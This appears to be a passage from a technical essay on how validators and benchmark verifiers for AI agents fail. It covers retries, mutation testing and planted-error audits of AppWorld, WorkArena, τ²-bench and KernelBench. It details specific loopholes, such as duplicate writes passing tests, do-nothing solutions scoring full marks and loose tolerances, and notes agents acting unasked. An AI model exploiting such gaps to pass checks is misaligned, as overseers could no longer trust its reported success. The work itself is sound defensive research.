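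Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how many unnecessary blocks different rules cause for AI agents that manage computer systems, for example by restarting jobs or deleting files. Something else may change the system while an agent is planning an action, so a guard checks the action just before it takes effect. The researchers tested each guard on changes that made the action unsafe and on changes that left it safe.

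| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Unlisted hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Version | The record has changed | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Predicate | A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 5 of 5 |

All three guards stopped every unsafe change that the listed conditions covered. The researchers then added five hazards outside those conditions, such as an approval that had expired in the meantime. The predicate guard let all five through, while the two cruder guards stopped three of them because the record had changed.

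The percentages depend on the mix of changes in the test, but the trade-off is general. For example, the shop could reject any refund if somebody has edited the order since the email arrived. That rule would block a refund just because a colleague had corrected a phone number, but it would also catch some problems that nobody had thought to list. Before the shop relaxes a rule with many false rejections, it should check which wrong records only that rule catches.

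### What retrying until acceptance does

Retries can turn rejections into misses. Suppose the 10,000 records in the shop's table were all first attempts, each for a different email, and the shop now retries each of the 800 rejected ones until the validator accepts an output. The share of attempts that are correct and accepted is a = 0.9016, the share that are wrong and accepted is b = 0.0184, and the share that the validator rejects is r = 0.08.

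If every retry behaves like a first attempt, a request can end in a wrong accepted record on the first attempt, with probability b, on the second, with probability r·b, on the third, with probability r²·b, and so on. The total is

b + r·b + r²·b + … = b / (1 − r) = b / (a + b)

which is 184 / 9,200, or 2%. So 16 of the 800 retried requests end in a wrong refund, and the total rises from 184 to 200.

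The formula is the residual error rate from the full table. Retrying leaves that rate unchanged but extends it to requests that would otherwise have failed visibly. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same formula and add that the average number of attempts is 1 / (a + b), here about 1.09. They also consider tasks with several steps, where errors accumulate. If each step ends wrong 2% of the time and nothing later corrects it, a ten-step task goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.

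However, the model may have failed on those 800 emails because they are difficult. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 emails are long, confusing threads, and all 800 rejections come from them. The validator accepts the other 200 records for these threads, but 20 of them are wrong. At that 10% error rate, the 800 retried requests produce 80 wrong refunds, which brings the total to 264.

| | No retries | Retries like first attempts | Retried emails harder |
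|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds paid | 184 | 200 | 264 |
| Visible failures | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Retries needed | 0 | About 870 | About 4,000 |

Visible failures fall to zero in both cases, so a manager who watches only those would see the same improvement. But the log contains a clue, because the validator rejects 8% of retries in one case and 80% in the other. The shop should therefore record the attempt number with every output.

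In Verma's study, the validator rejected 229 of 2,421 first attempts (9.5%) and 19 of 247 retries (7.7%) for models other than Haiku. For Haiku, it rejected 403 of 854 retries (47.2%). The retries included the error message, which probably helped them pass. A low rejection rate does not show that the accepted content was right.

What the model sees before it retries makes a difference. According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model set to temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, gives the same reply to the same input, so retrying without changing the prompt achieves nothing. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations for a blocked action, in situations where no retry was safe:

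- When a model learned only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, it tried again in 48.2% of cases.
- With the current record instead of the copy, it tried again in 26.6%.
- With the current record and a notice that a safety condition had failed, it tried again in 5.2%.
- When the notice also named the condition and the value that broke it, it tried again in 1.6%.

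Precise messages may have a drawback in the shop's case. If the message states that the amount exceeds the order total of €60, the model might write €60, which the validator accepts even if the agent promised a different amount.

A retry can also replace a correct output that the validator wrongly rejected. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when retrying is worthwhile for a system that would otherwise have used the flagged answer. Let N be the number of flagged answers and π the share of them that are really wrong. R is the share of wrong answers that a retry corrects, and D is the share of correct answers that a retry spoils. The number of correct answers then changes by

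N · (π·R − (1 − π)·D)

A check with many false alarms (a low π) can therefore do harm even if retries often succeed. On the paper's 1,319 test questions, none of the retry policies changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why a cheap model often can't match an expensive one by making many attempts and having a verifier pick out a good answer, as many researchers hoped at the time. They had models write short programs for two public benchmarks and used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. In one task, a function had to return the positive numbers from a list. One accepted program also turned decimals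 into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy on a task cannot exceed a / (a + b), the share of accepted answers that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models, and many of them could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many times they retried.

The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and their formulas give the following results.

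| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 42% |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 58% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. How many attempts are worthwhile depends on the cost of errors. If a correct accepted output is worth V, a wrong one costs C, and a share q of the accepted outputs is wrong, another attempt pays only if

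q < V / (V + C)

Suppose handling a refund by hand costs the shop €4 and a wrong refund costs it €50. The threshold is then 4 / 54, or 7.4%. The shop should retry if 2% of the accepted retries are wrong, but pass the email to a person if 10% are. In the programming experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

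Later work supports the main finding of Stroebl and colleagues, although they used models that are now old and could not explain why the share of wrong programs rose only slowly on some of them. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts reread mathematical solutions that a verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% to be faulty when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Some of these faulty solutions probably reached the correct final answer by bad reasoning, which matters more for training a model than for paying a refund. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply between the steps of a calculation by GPT-6 Astra, so a single error rate for all attempts did not fit their data.

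False rejections are less of a problem only if the model gets another attempt, which Stroebl and colleagues assumed it always would. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied an AI agent that repairs software, with a language model checking its work. When the agent had one attempt per problem, the check lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected some correct repairs. This measure doesn't count the wrong repairs that the check stopped, so a company worried about bad repairs might still want the check.

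Iyengar also repeated the comparison of weak and strong models on the programming benchmarks. The tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This finding and the 2024 result that weaker models have more wrong programs among their accepted ones can both be true, because the denominators differ. Iyengar's miss rate is a share of the wrong programs, while the 2024 residual error rate is a share of the accepted ones. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are probably subtler and harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. If the shop switches to a better model, it will probably pay fewer wrong refunds, but its validator may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

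## Checking that each rule can fire

A rule that never appears in the rejection log may be broken or may have had nothing to reject, and the log looks the same in both cases.

A rule can exist without ever rejecting anything for several reasons. The main program may never call it. It may read the wrong field, such as an order's list price instead of the total the customer paid. Or it may swallow its own error, as in this version of the shop's limit on refunds:

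```
def amount_within_total(record):
    try:
        return record["amount"] <= orders[record["order_number"]]["total"]
    except KeyError:
        return True
```

The last two lines accept the record whenever the program cannot find the order or its total. Somebody may have added them so that missing data would not stop all refunds. If a colleague later renames the column `total` to `total_paid`, every lookup fails and the rule accepts any amount, without an error message.

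*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a similar fault in a program that decided whether a monitoring system was fit for release. One of the databases it needed wasn't ready, so some of its checks raised errors. The program set those checks aside, found no violations among the rest and approved the release. In one group neither of the two checks had run, and in another only six of the eight had. This went on for about two weeks, and the only sign of it was that the program finished unusually fast, in 48 seconds. Jeon added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and made the program compare the number of checks that ran with the number that should have. The refund rule needs the same change, so that a person sees the record if the rule cannot find the total.

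Silent failures in checks are not rare. *VerifierBench* dropped 35 tasks taken from another benchmark because the program that read their test results counted skipped tests as passes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports an audit that stopped running without raising an alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) mentions 67 production checks that ran empty code for months.

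### Mutation testing

An obvious precaution is to write a test for each rule, consisting of a record that breaks the rule and the verdict it should get. But a test can pass without checking anything. *Bounded Loops* reports searching its project's 2,811 tests and finding 14 that checked only the items of a list, without ensuring that the list had any. Three security tests still passed when the software was altered to offer no tools. One of them required that no tool accept a file path, which is trivially true if there are no tools.

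The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* didn't trust a test just because it passed, and deliberately recreated the failures that the tests were supposed to catch. Mutation testing does this systematically. It dates from the 1970s, and a well-known early account is by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. The tester makes a copy of the program with one small error in it, called a mutant, and runs the program's tests on the copy. If any test fails, the tests have detected the mutant (many papers say "killed"). If they all pass, the mutant has survived. The result over many mutants is

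mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − harmless mutants)

where a harmless mutant is one whose change makes no difference to what the program does. Papers call these equivalent mutants.

Real errors are often larger than the planted ones, so we need a reason to think that small errors are informative about larger ones. DeMillo and colleagues observed that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues add the assumption that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one.

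Here the program is the validator, and its tests are sample records with known verdicts. A mutation score of 90% means that the tests detect 90% of the errors planted in the validator's code. The score doesn't measure the validator's coverage, which is the share of wrong refund records it rejects.

### Mutating the refund limit

The rule `amount <= total` limits a refund to the order total. The shop might test it on an order with a list price of €90, for which the customer paid €80 after a discount. In one test the validator should accept a refund of €20, and in another it should reject a refund of €100. The table shows which of five mutants these tests detect, and what two further tests would add. The further tests are a refund of exactly €80, which the validator should accept, and a refund of €80.01, which it should reject.

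| Change | Mutated rule | Detected by €20 or €100 | Detected by €80 | Detected by €80.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rule, or make it accept everything | `True` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invert it | `amount > total` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shift the boundary | `amount < total` | No | Yes | No |
| Loosen the limit by a euro | `amount <= total + 1` | No | No | Yes |
| Read the wrong field | `amount <= list_price` | No | No | Yes |

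The first two tests detect two of the five mutants, a score of 40%. All four tests together detect all five.

The shifted boundary differs from the original rule only when the refund equals the order total, so only a test of that case can detect it. The case matters to the shop because many customers return everything they ordered, and a validator with this error would reject every full refund. The first two tests miss the wrong field because both refund amounts are far from both the list price and the order total. If the test order had no discount, all four tests would miss it, because the list price and the total would be equal.

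Some survivors are harmless. Suppose the validator requires the amount to be above zero and at most the order's total, and treats an unknown order as having a total of zero. These limits reject every record with an unknown order, so deleting the rule that the order must exist changes no verdict, and no test of verdicts can detect the deletion. The deletion does change the error message, which may matter to the shop if the model receives that message before it retries.

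Sorting survivors into gaps and harmless changes usually means reading code, which is slow. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), in which language models write the mutants, automates part of the work by running a larger set of tests on each survivor. If the larger set detects the mutant, the original tests have a gap. Otherwise, the mutant could still be either kind. The shop could similarly run the original validator and the mutant on all 10,000 stored records. Any record on which the two disagree would make a good new test, once somebody has worked out the right verdict.

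### Deleting 112 refusals one at a time

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, applied one kind of change, deletion, throughout a program that checks evidence bundles, which package claimed results with the files that support them. The program recomputes the results from the files and refuses the bundle if something doesn't match. An outside engineer had found that it accepted some bundles with false numbers. Hill merged the engineer's repair, found four more defects by hand, and then asked how many of the program's refusals anyone had ever seen work.

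The source code contained 112 statements that record a reason for refusing a bundle, which Hill calls refusal sites. A script deleted them one at a time and, after each deletion, ran 114 tests along with one valid bundle and 16 bundles with deliberate errors. These runs detected 37 of the deletions and missed 75. The resulting score, 37 / 112 or 0.330, measures how many of the deletions were detected, not how many false bundles the program caught. Most of the 75 refusals probably worked, but if one had stopped working, every test would still have passed.

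The 16 faulty bundles were included to show that the program could reject a bundle, but on their own they exposed only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could have exposed at most 16, because a bundle that breaks one rule gets through only when that rule is deleted, and a bundle that breaks two is still rejected when either one is deleted. Similarly, a test refund record with both an unknown order and an unlisted currency tests neither rule. Each test record should break exactly one rule, so the number of test records has to grow with the number of rules.

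Hill then measured the effect of two kinds of repair.

| State of the program | Refusals tested | Deletions noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After fixing the four defects | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After adding 75 tests, one per survivor | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
| A later version | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

After the four defects were fixed, the tests still covered 37 of the original 112 refusals. The fixes also added seven refusals, five of them untested. Most teams respond to an audit this way. It fixes the defects that the audit found, but those were only a sample, and the rest of the program was as poorly tested as before.

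Much of the jump to 0.941 follows from how the tests were chosen, as Hill acknowledges, because a test written to detect a particular deletion will detect it. The work did establish that each tested refusal can be triggered by some input, which nobody knew beforehand. It also found refusals that no bundle could trigger, and the final score leaves out three of these. When Hill later added twelve refusals for a new type of bundle, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.972, because new rules tend to be added without tests. The project now runs the deletions automatically and requires a score of at least 0.99. A full run took under six minutes, so a team with a dozen rules could do one after every change.

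One mistake in this study would be easy to repeat. The first run after the repairs counted all 119 mutants as detected because some tests were already failing before the script deleted anything. The script now starts only if the unmodified program passes all its tests.

The other mishap happened on a Windows computer with default settings, where the download changed the line endings in the test files. The program still refused all 20 faulty bundles that existed by then, but for 14 of them it no longer gave the reason the bundle was meant to demonstrate. Something similar could happen in the shop if a test record with an unlisted currency refers to an order that somebody has since deleted from the test database. The validator would keep rejecting the record because the order is missing, even if the currency rule had stopped working. A test should therefore check which rule rejected the record,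 as Hill's 75 new tests do.

All these figures come from one author's measurements of one program, so 0.330 is weak evidence about other validators. Still, the program had 114 passing tests and had just been through an outside audit, which is probably more checking than most validators get.

### Changes that another rule hides

*VerifierBench* used mutation to check its test cases before grading programs that language models had written. Each of its 222 tasks comes with a reference verifier and a set of right and wrong solutions. Each mutation altered the reference verifier by removing a check, making it accept everything, or changing how it handled states and test results. Each task had between two and eleven mutations, which gave 1,410 combinations of task and mutation.

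An alteration counted as detected only if the original and altered verifiers both returned valid verdicts on the same solution and the verdicts differed. A crash did not count, which is sensible for validators because it shows only that the altered program is broken, not that any test case depends on the altered check.

*VerifierBench* reports that the test cases detected every alteration. This result is partly built in, because the researchers kept only tasks that passed this check, although none of the 45 tasks they dropped had failed it. The alterations were also rather crude. Solutions that expose a missing check may not expose a slightly wrong one, as with the refunds of €20 and €100.

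In some tasks, a second check rejected the same solutions as the altered one, so the verdict stayed the same. The researchers then disabled the second check in both copies and compared them again. They document 87 such combinations and treat them as weaker evidence, since the test cases reveal the alteration only when the other check is disabled. Similarly, deleting the shop's rule that an order must exist is harmless as long as unknown orders have a total of zero. But if somebody changes how the validator looks up totals, the rule may become the only protection against made-up order numbers, so it is worth testing separately.

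### Mutants of formally verified checkers

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) tested whether any mutants survive when a program has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The test used three checkers written by AI agents. Each one reads a certificate, a step-by-step justification for an answer such as "no solution exists", and accepts or rejects it. Verification software had confirmed the proof that these checkers accept only valid certificates.

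Philipp sampled 500 mutants from the three checkers and 14 small example programs, and 492 of the mutants compiled. A mutant counted as detected if the verification software could no longer confirm the proof. Detection did not depend on the tests, so the score measures how tightly the specification constrains the code.

| Program | Mutants detected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Checker for LRAT certificates (true-or-false logic) | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
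| Checker for ASP certificates (rule-based programs) | 108 of 138 | 78.3% |
| Checker for SMT certificates (logic with arithmetic) | 111 of 125 | 88.8% |
| 14 example programs | 90 of 109 | 82.6% |

These scores include harmless mutants in the denominator. An AI agent read the code of the 96 survivors and sorted them by why they had survived:

| Reason | Survivors |
|---|---|
| The mutant rejects more than the original, which the specification allows | 32 |
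| The change affects code that reads certificates, and later code checks its output | 25 |
| An example program has no specification for its result, or too loose a one | 19 |
| The change is harmless | 10 |
| The change affects the code that reports the verdict, which the proof did not cover | 5 |
| The change affects a starting state that the specification leaves open | 5 |

Excluding the ten harmless mutants raises the overall score from 80.5% to 82.2%. Philipp only partly confirmed the sorting, by running a subset of the survivors to see whether their behaviour matched the explanation. The scores also don't show that the LRAT checker has the weakest specification, because the breakdown doesn't list which checker each survivor came from.

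The largest group survived because the specification forbids wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections, so a checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy it. That may be tolerable for certificates, where a wrong rejection only means losing an answer, but a refund validator with the same gap in its specification could turn away every customer.

The five survivors in the reporting code are the most worrying. Philipp wrote six more mutants of this kind by hand, and all six passed verification. One altered version of a checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, although the proof about its rules still held. After the agents extended the proof to cover the reporting code, verification detected all 23 mutants of this kind. The shop can more simply run some of its tests through the whole system and confirm that a rejected record leads to no payment. Testing each rule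 by itself would not reveal that the payment program ignores the verdict.

Another part of the system, a program that reads logical formulas, had no proof and relied on tests that the agents had written. Those tests missed 15 of the 18 mutants aimed at it. One of the 15 replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", the same error as the shifted refund limit. It took 101 new tests to detect all 18.

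### Rules that nobody wrote

The shop could raise its mutation score to 100% and still pay €80 where the support agent promised €20. Mutation testing deletes or inverts existing rules, so it can't reveal that no rule compares the amount with the promise. If every rule already works, writing tests that raise the score from 40% to 100% leaves the validator with the same 184 misses. New tests reduce that number only if they expose a broken rule and somebody repairs it.

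In Hill's study, three of the four defects found by hand involved refusals that had survived deletion, so the survivors were a good guide to where the program was weak. Deleting refusals could not have revealed the fourth defect, which came from a requirement that had no refusal at all. After the score reached 1.000, the same outside engineer reported another kind of bundle that the program accepted and should have refused.

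Mutation also covers only the kinds of error that the tester plants. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five applications, which linked 73% of the faults to common kinds of mutants but could not link 17% to any mutant. Hill's script recognised only one way of writing a refusal, so it never tested six refusals that the program wrote differently.

Finding rules that a validator lacks requires a source other than its code. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* had built up checks through incidents and reviews, and the project later compared them with 84 items from established security guidance. The checks covered 69 of the items, and mutating them could not have revealed the other 15. For refunds, the shop's requirements table serves as the outside source. Planting errors in correct refund records, rather than in the validator, shows which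 errors the validator accepts.

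## Planting errors in correct outputs

The shop can test the validator without waiting for the model to make a mistake. Somebody takes a correct refund record, changes one thing to make it wrong, and runs the validator on it. The altered copy is called a mutant, as in mutation testing, but here the error is put in the record instead of the validator. Any mutant that the validator accepts counts as a miss.

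For example, take a correct record that refunds €20 for late delivery on an order of €80.

| Planted error | Altered record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | The amount is the text "twenty" | Rejected |
| Unlisted currency | The currency is "euros" | Rejected |
| Amount above the limit | €120 | Rejected |
| Wrong amount within the limit | €80 | Accepted |
| Wrong currency from the list | 20 US dollars | Accepted |
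| Wrong order | Another customer's order, worth €60 | Accepted |
| Duplicate | The correct record, sent a second time | Accepted |

The validator has so few rules that the shop could have predicted all of these verdicts from its requirements table. The test is more useful for a validator with dozens of rules, or one with a rule that looks right in the code but fails in practice.

### The procedure

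1. Collect outputs that are correct, and make sure the validator accepts them.
2. Plant one error of a named kind in each copy.
3. Confirm, without using the validator, that the altered output is wrong.
4. Run the validator on it.
5. Count the accepted mutants separately for each kind of error.

Stored answers are a convenient source of correct outputs, but they may be wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, checked the stored answer keys for 945 simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks and found that 360 of them (38%) contradicted the task. Often the program that generated the tasks had picked random values separately for the request and the key, so the two named different products. Other keys ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock". The agents got 46.8% of tasks right when graded against keys rebuilt from the requests, but would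 have scored 27.5% with the stored keys. Planting errors in these stored answers would often have meant altering an answer that was already wrong.

Running the validator on the unaltered outputs exposes some of these problems. If it rejects an original, its rejection of the altered version doesn't show that it caught the planted error. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) planted errors to find out which verdicts they could rely on from the official verifiers of several benchmarks. One benchmark was Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its own reference solutions failed its tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and on ten more there was no verdict. The researchers blamed their own computer set-up and left these tasks out.

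As with the tests for single rules, each mutant should contain only one error. Zhang and colleagues mostly used near-misses, which they made by removing one step from a correct solution or changing one value to a neighbouring one. As controls, they added a solution that does nothing, which should fail, and harmless variations, such as looking up a record one extra time, which should pass. The harmless variations test for false rejections, which the near-misses cannot detect.

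They ran all of these on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The verifier gave the right verdict on every test case for 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the solution that does nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, catching only 53% of a task's near-misses on average. On 23 tasks, doing nothing earned full marks because the correct response changes no data and the verifier checked only for data changes.

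### Planted errors that turn out to be harmless

Altered outputs can still be correct, so treating them all as wrong without checking can inflate the miss rate. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered outputs by cutting the reference solution's script short or damaging its output files, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record. The official tests accepted 44 of them, which would be a miss rate of 33% if every altered output were wrong. But the researchers examined the 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. In 15 of these, the cut had removed only something without effect, such as a line that prints a message. The other ten were misses, giving a miss rate of about 10% if the 89 rejected outputs were all wrong.

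The same thing happened with DeepSWE, a benchmark of software changes. Deleting one line from the correct change still earned full marks on 50 of 106 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation. The researchers therefore reported only the results of deleting a whole block of changed code. The incomplete change still earned full marks on 36 tasks.

It is easy to confirm that a planted change is an error in most of the shop's fields, because any other amount or order number is wrong. It is harder for the reason field, where a record that gives "late parcel" instead of "late delivery" may be acceptable.

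### The audit of AppWorld and WorkArena

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) used planted errors to audit the verifiers of two benchmarks for AI agents. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, such as those for payments, music and messages. In WorkArena, they use a web browser to fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a commercial system for office work. Both verifiers inspect the data an agent leaves behind.

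For every task, the benchmark supplies a reference solution. Abrich changed one thing in it, ran the altered version from a fresh start and called the verifier. The AppWorld part covered 48 tasks, made up of three variants of each of 16 templates. Some of the edits left required work undone or did it wrongly:

- claim success and change nothing (48 runs)
- leave out the last change to the data (48 runs)
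- make only the first of several similar changes (39 runs)
- write one wrong value (33 runs)

AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with planted errors. WorkArena's verifier rejected 84 of 93 comparable runs, and the other nine were harmless because each had skipped a field whose default value was already what the task asked for. Abrich also gave the verifiers 118 correct solutions to the wrong task, which differed from the right one in a single detail such as an amount or a recipient, and they rejected all of them.

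On this evidence, both verifiers look almost perfect. They looked less reliable when Abrich planted errors in which the output did everything the task required and something extra.

#### Duplicate writes in AppWorld

In AppWorld, the extra action repeated the last change to the data. The tests accepted 39 of the 48 runs, but repeating an action often has no effect. For example, liking a song twice has the same result as liking it once. Abrich therefore ran an end-state check, a separate program that reads the application's data directly, on each run before calling the verifier. AppWorld counts the rows each run adds, updates or removes, and the check compared these counts with those from the correct run.

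In 33 of the 39 accepted runs, the counts were the same. Abrich classes these as unconfirmed rather than harmless, because the check counted changes without comparing values. The other six were definite misses, covering all three variants of two templates.

One of these templates asks the agent to request money from coworkers who have not paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. The altered run sends four, so one coworker gets the same request twice. In simplified form, with invented names, the test works like this:

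```
expected = {"Ana": 20, "Ben": 20, "Cleo": 20}
found = {r.receiver: r.amount for r in new_requests}
assert found == expected
assert len(new_requests) == len(expected)  # the repair
```

The second line stores each request under its recipient's name, so a second request to Ana overwrites the first and the comparison still succeeds. In the other template, an agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests miss repeated songs in much the same way.

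Abrich repaired the tests by adding one assertion to each template, like the last line above. The assertions require exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money, and require the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 older runs by real agents that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, however, the agent had also started playing music without being asked. Neither version of the tests detected this, because a rule that counts songs in a queue doesn't check the player.

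#### Extra fields in WorkArena

WorkArena has a rule against unrequested changes. Its verifier checks the fields the task names, and a script in the web page sets a flag if the agent changes any other field. The flag exists only in the page, so it is lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads. A person reading this code would probably still mark the requirement as encoded.

Abrich compared runs that filled in the requested fields with runs that also filled in one extra field, and read the saved record back to confirm the extra value was there. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field, which covered 12 fields on two forms. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result, 27 because WorkArena gave each run a new serial number and 21 because the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled.

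WorkArena's software calls the verifier after every step the agent takes, so an agent that fills in one field at a time gets checked more often. Abrich repeated the experiment with a check after each field.

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | Rejected |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | Rejected |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | Passed |

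This probably happens because a browser reports a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. If the text field comes last, clicking the submit button is what moves the cursor out, and the new page erases the flag before the verifier reads it. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

A surprising pass can come from a fault in the test. An earlier version of the audit counted nine more misses on a form for computer hardware. Abrich later found that the test program had overwritten the serial number that the verifier expected. Without that change, the verifier would have rejected the saved records, which contained the wrong serial number.

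#### How far the results go

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results do not show how often the verifiers accept wrong work in general. The six duplicates are also closer to two observations than to six, because the verdicts were identical in 107 of the 109 groups where Abrich tried the same edit on several variants of a template.

Agents sometimes repeat payment requests without being prompted to. Among 249 published AppWorld runs from 2024 that created a request, 29 made the same call twice, and six of these left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed the tests and came from tasks other than the two with the gap, so nobody knows how often the gap has let a real duplicate through. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, but has published the code and the evidence.

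### Checking that nothing else changed

A full description of an action includes a postcondition, which states what must be true afterwards, and a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. The term "frame condition" comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They saw that it is hard to state everything an action leaves unchanged, because the list never ends. Both verifiers in Abrich's audit were good at checking the postcondition, and every confirmed miss was a violation of the frame condition.

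Abrich cites a similar result by Sun, who altered the final data in three agent benchmarks, including AppWorld, and reran the official evaluators. The evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed all changed data outside the task, though they all came from one benchmark.

It is usually possible to list the changes a task may make and reject all others, which helps because nobody can list everything that must not change. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a checker that compares the database before and after a task and counts any added, removed or modified row as unauthorised unless it matches a list of permitted changes. The comparison ignores columns that always vary, which go on a separate list. If a task's author forgets either list, the checker reports too much damage rather than too little.

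Each entry in the list of permitted changes must identify its row by a field that the task doesn't alter. Suppose the shop's list allows changes to "the order with status *delivered*". A correct refund sets the status to *refunded*, so the entry no longer matches and the checker reports a false violation. The entry should use the order number instead.

A task's goal alone usually does not determine which changes the agent may make. For example, an agent can book the right meeting but also send an unwanted email. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the task writer has to specify which object and which fields the agent may edit, whether it may notify anyone, and whether the request covers related items in other tools.

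For a €20 refund, the shop would permit one new payment of €20 on the right order and a change to that order's status. Before any money moves, the validator can enforce part of this by looking up earlier refunds and rejecting records with unexpected fields, which JSON Schema allows by default. But it can't check what the payment program will do with the record, so the shop needs to compare its data before and after the payment, ideally before the change becomes final. Abrich mentions EffectMatch, a system that compares the changes an agent is about to make with an approved outcome and blocks them if they differ.

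The price of such a check is more false rejections. Fields may vary for good reasons, and a task can have several acceptable outcomes.

### Faults in GPU programs

AppWorld and WorkArena look for particular values. Other checks accept anything close enough to the right answer, and this tolerance can hide errors. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, studied KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips (GPUs). Its check runs the model's kernel on five sets of random inputs and compares each result with that of a reference program. It accepts a result if

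|result − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · |reference|

Here the model's output is a program, so the planted errors are changes to its code. The researchers applied about 120 rewriting rules to correct kernels for 188 problems, which produced 10,303 mutants. They discarded mutants that would not compile, duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original.

To show that a mutant was wrong, Du and colleagues looked for a "kill witness", an input on which the mutant fails the comparison but the correct kernel passes. They found one for 7,384 mutants. They left out another 869 that had none, because those mutants might be harmless.

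KernelBench's own check accepted 1,248 of the 7,384 demonstrably faulty kernels, or 16.9%. The share varied greatly between kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example | Faulty kernels | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Minus instead of plus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties resolved the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The last few items skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
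| Synchronisation | One part doesn't wait for another | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Results stored with too few digits | 271 | 78.6% |

(The paper's breakdown by kind covers 7,362 of the 7,384.)

Validators miss some errors because the test inputs never trigger them. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. Many kernels include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and deleting that step changes nothing on these inputs. Drawing more random numbers from the same range would not expose the error. The test data also come in sizes that divide evenly among the chip's processors, so code that handles leftover items never runs.

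Validators miss precision errors because of the tolerance they allow. One problem applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is at least 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. A rule that lets the parts of an invoice differ from its total by up to €1 has the same flaw when the total is 80 cents.

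The 78.6% acceptance rate depends heavily on one rewriting rule, which stores results in a less precise number format. This rule produced 183 of the 271 precision mutants, and the check accepted 169 of those 183. It accepted half of the other 88.

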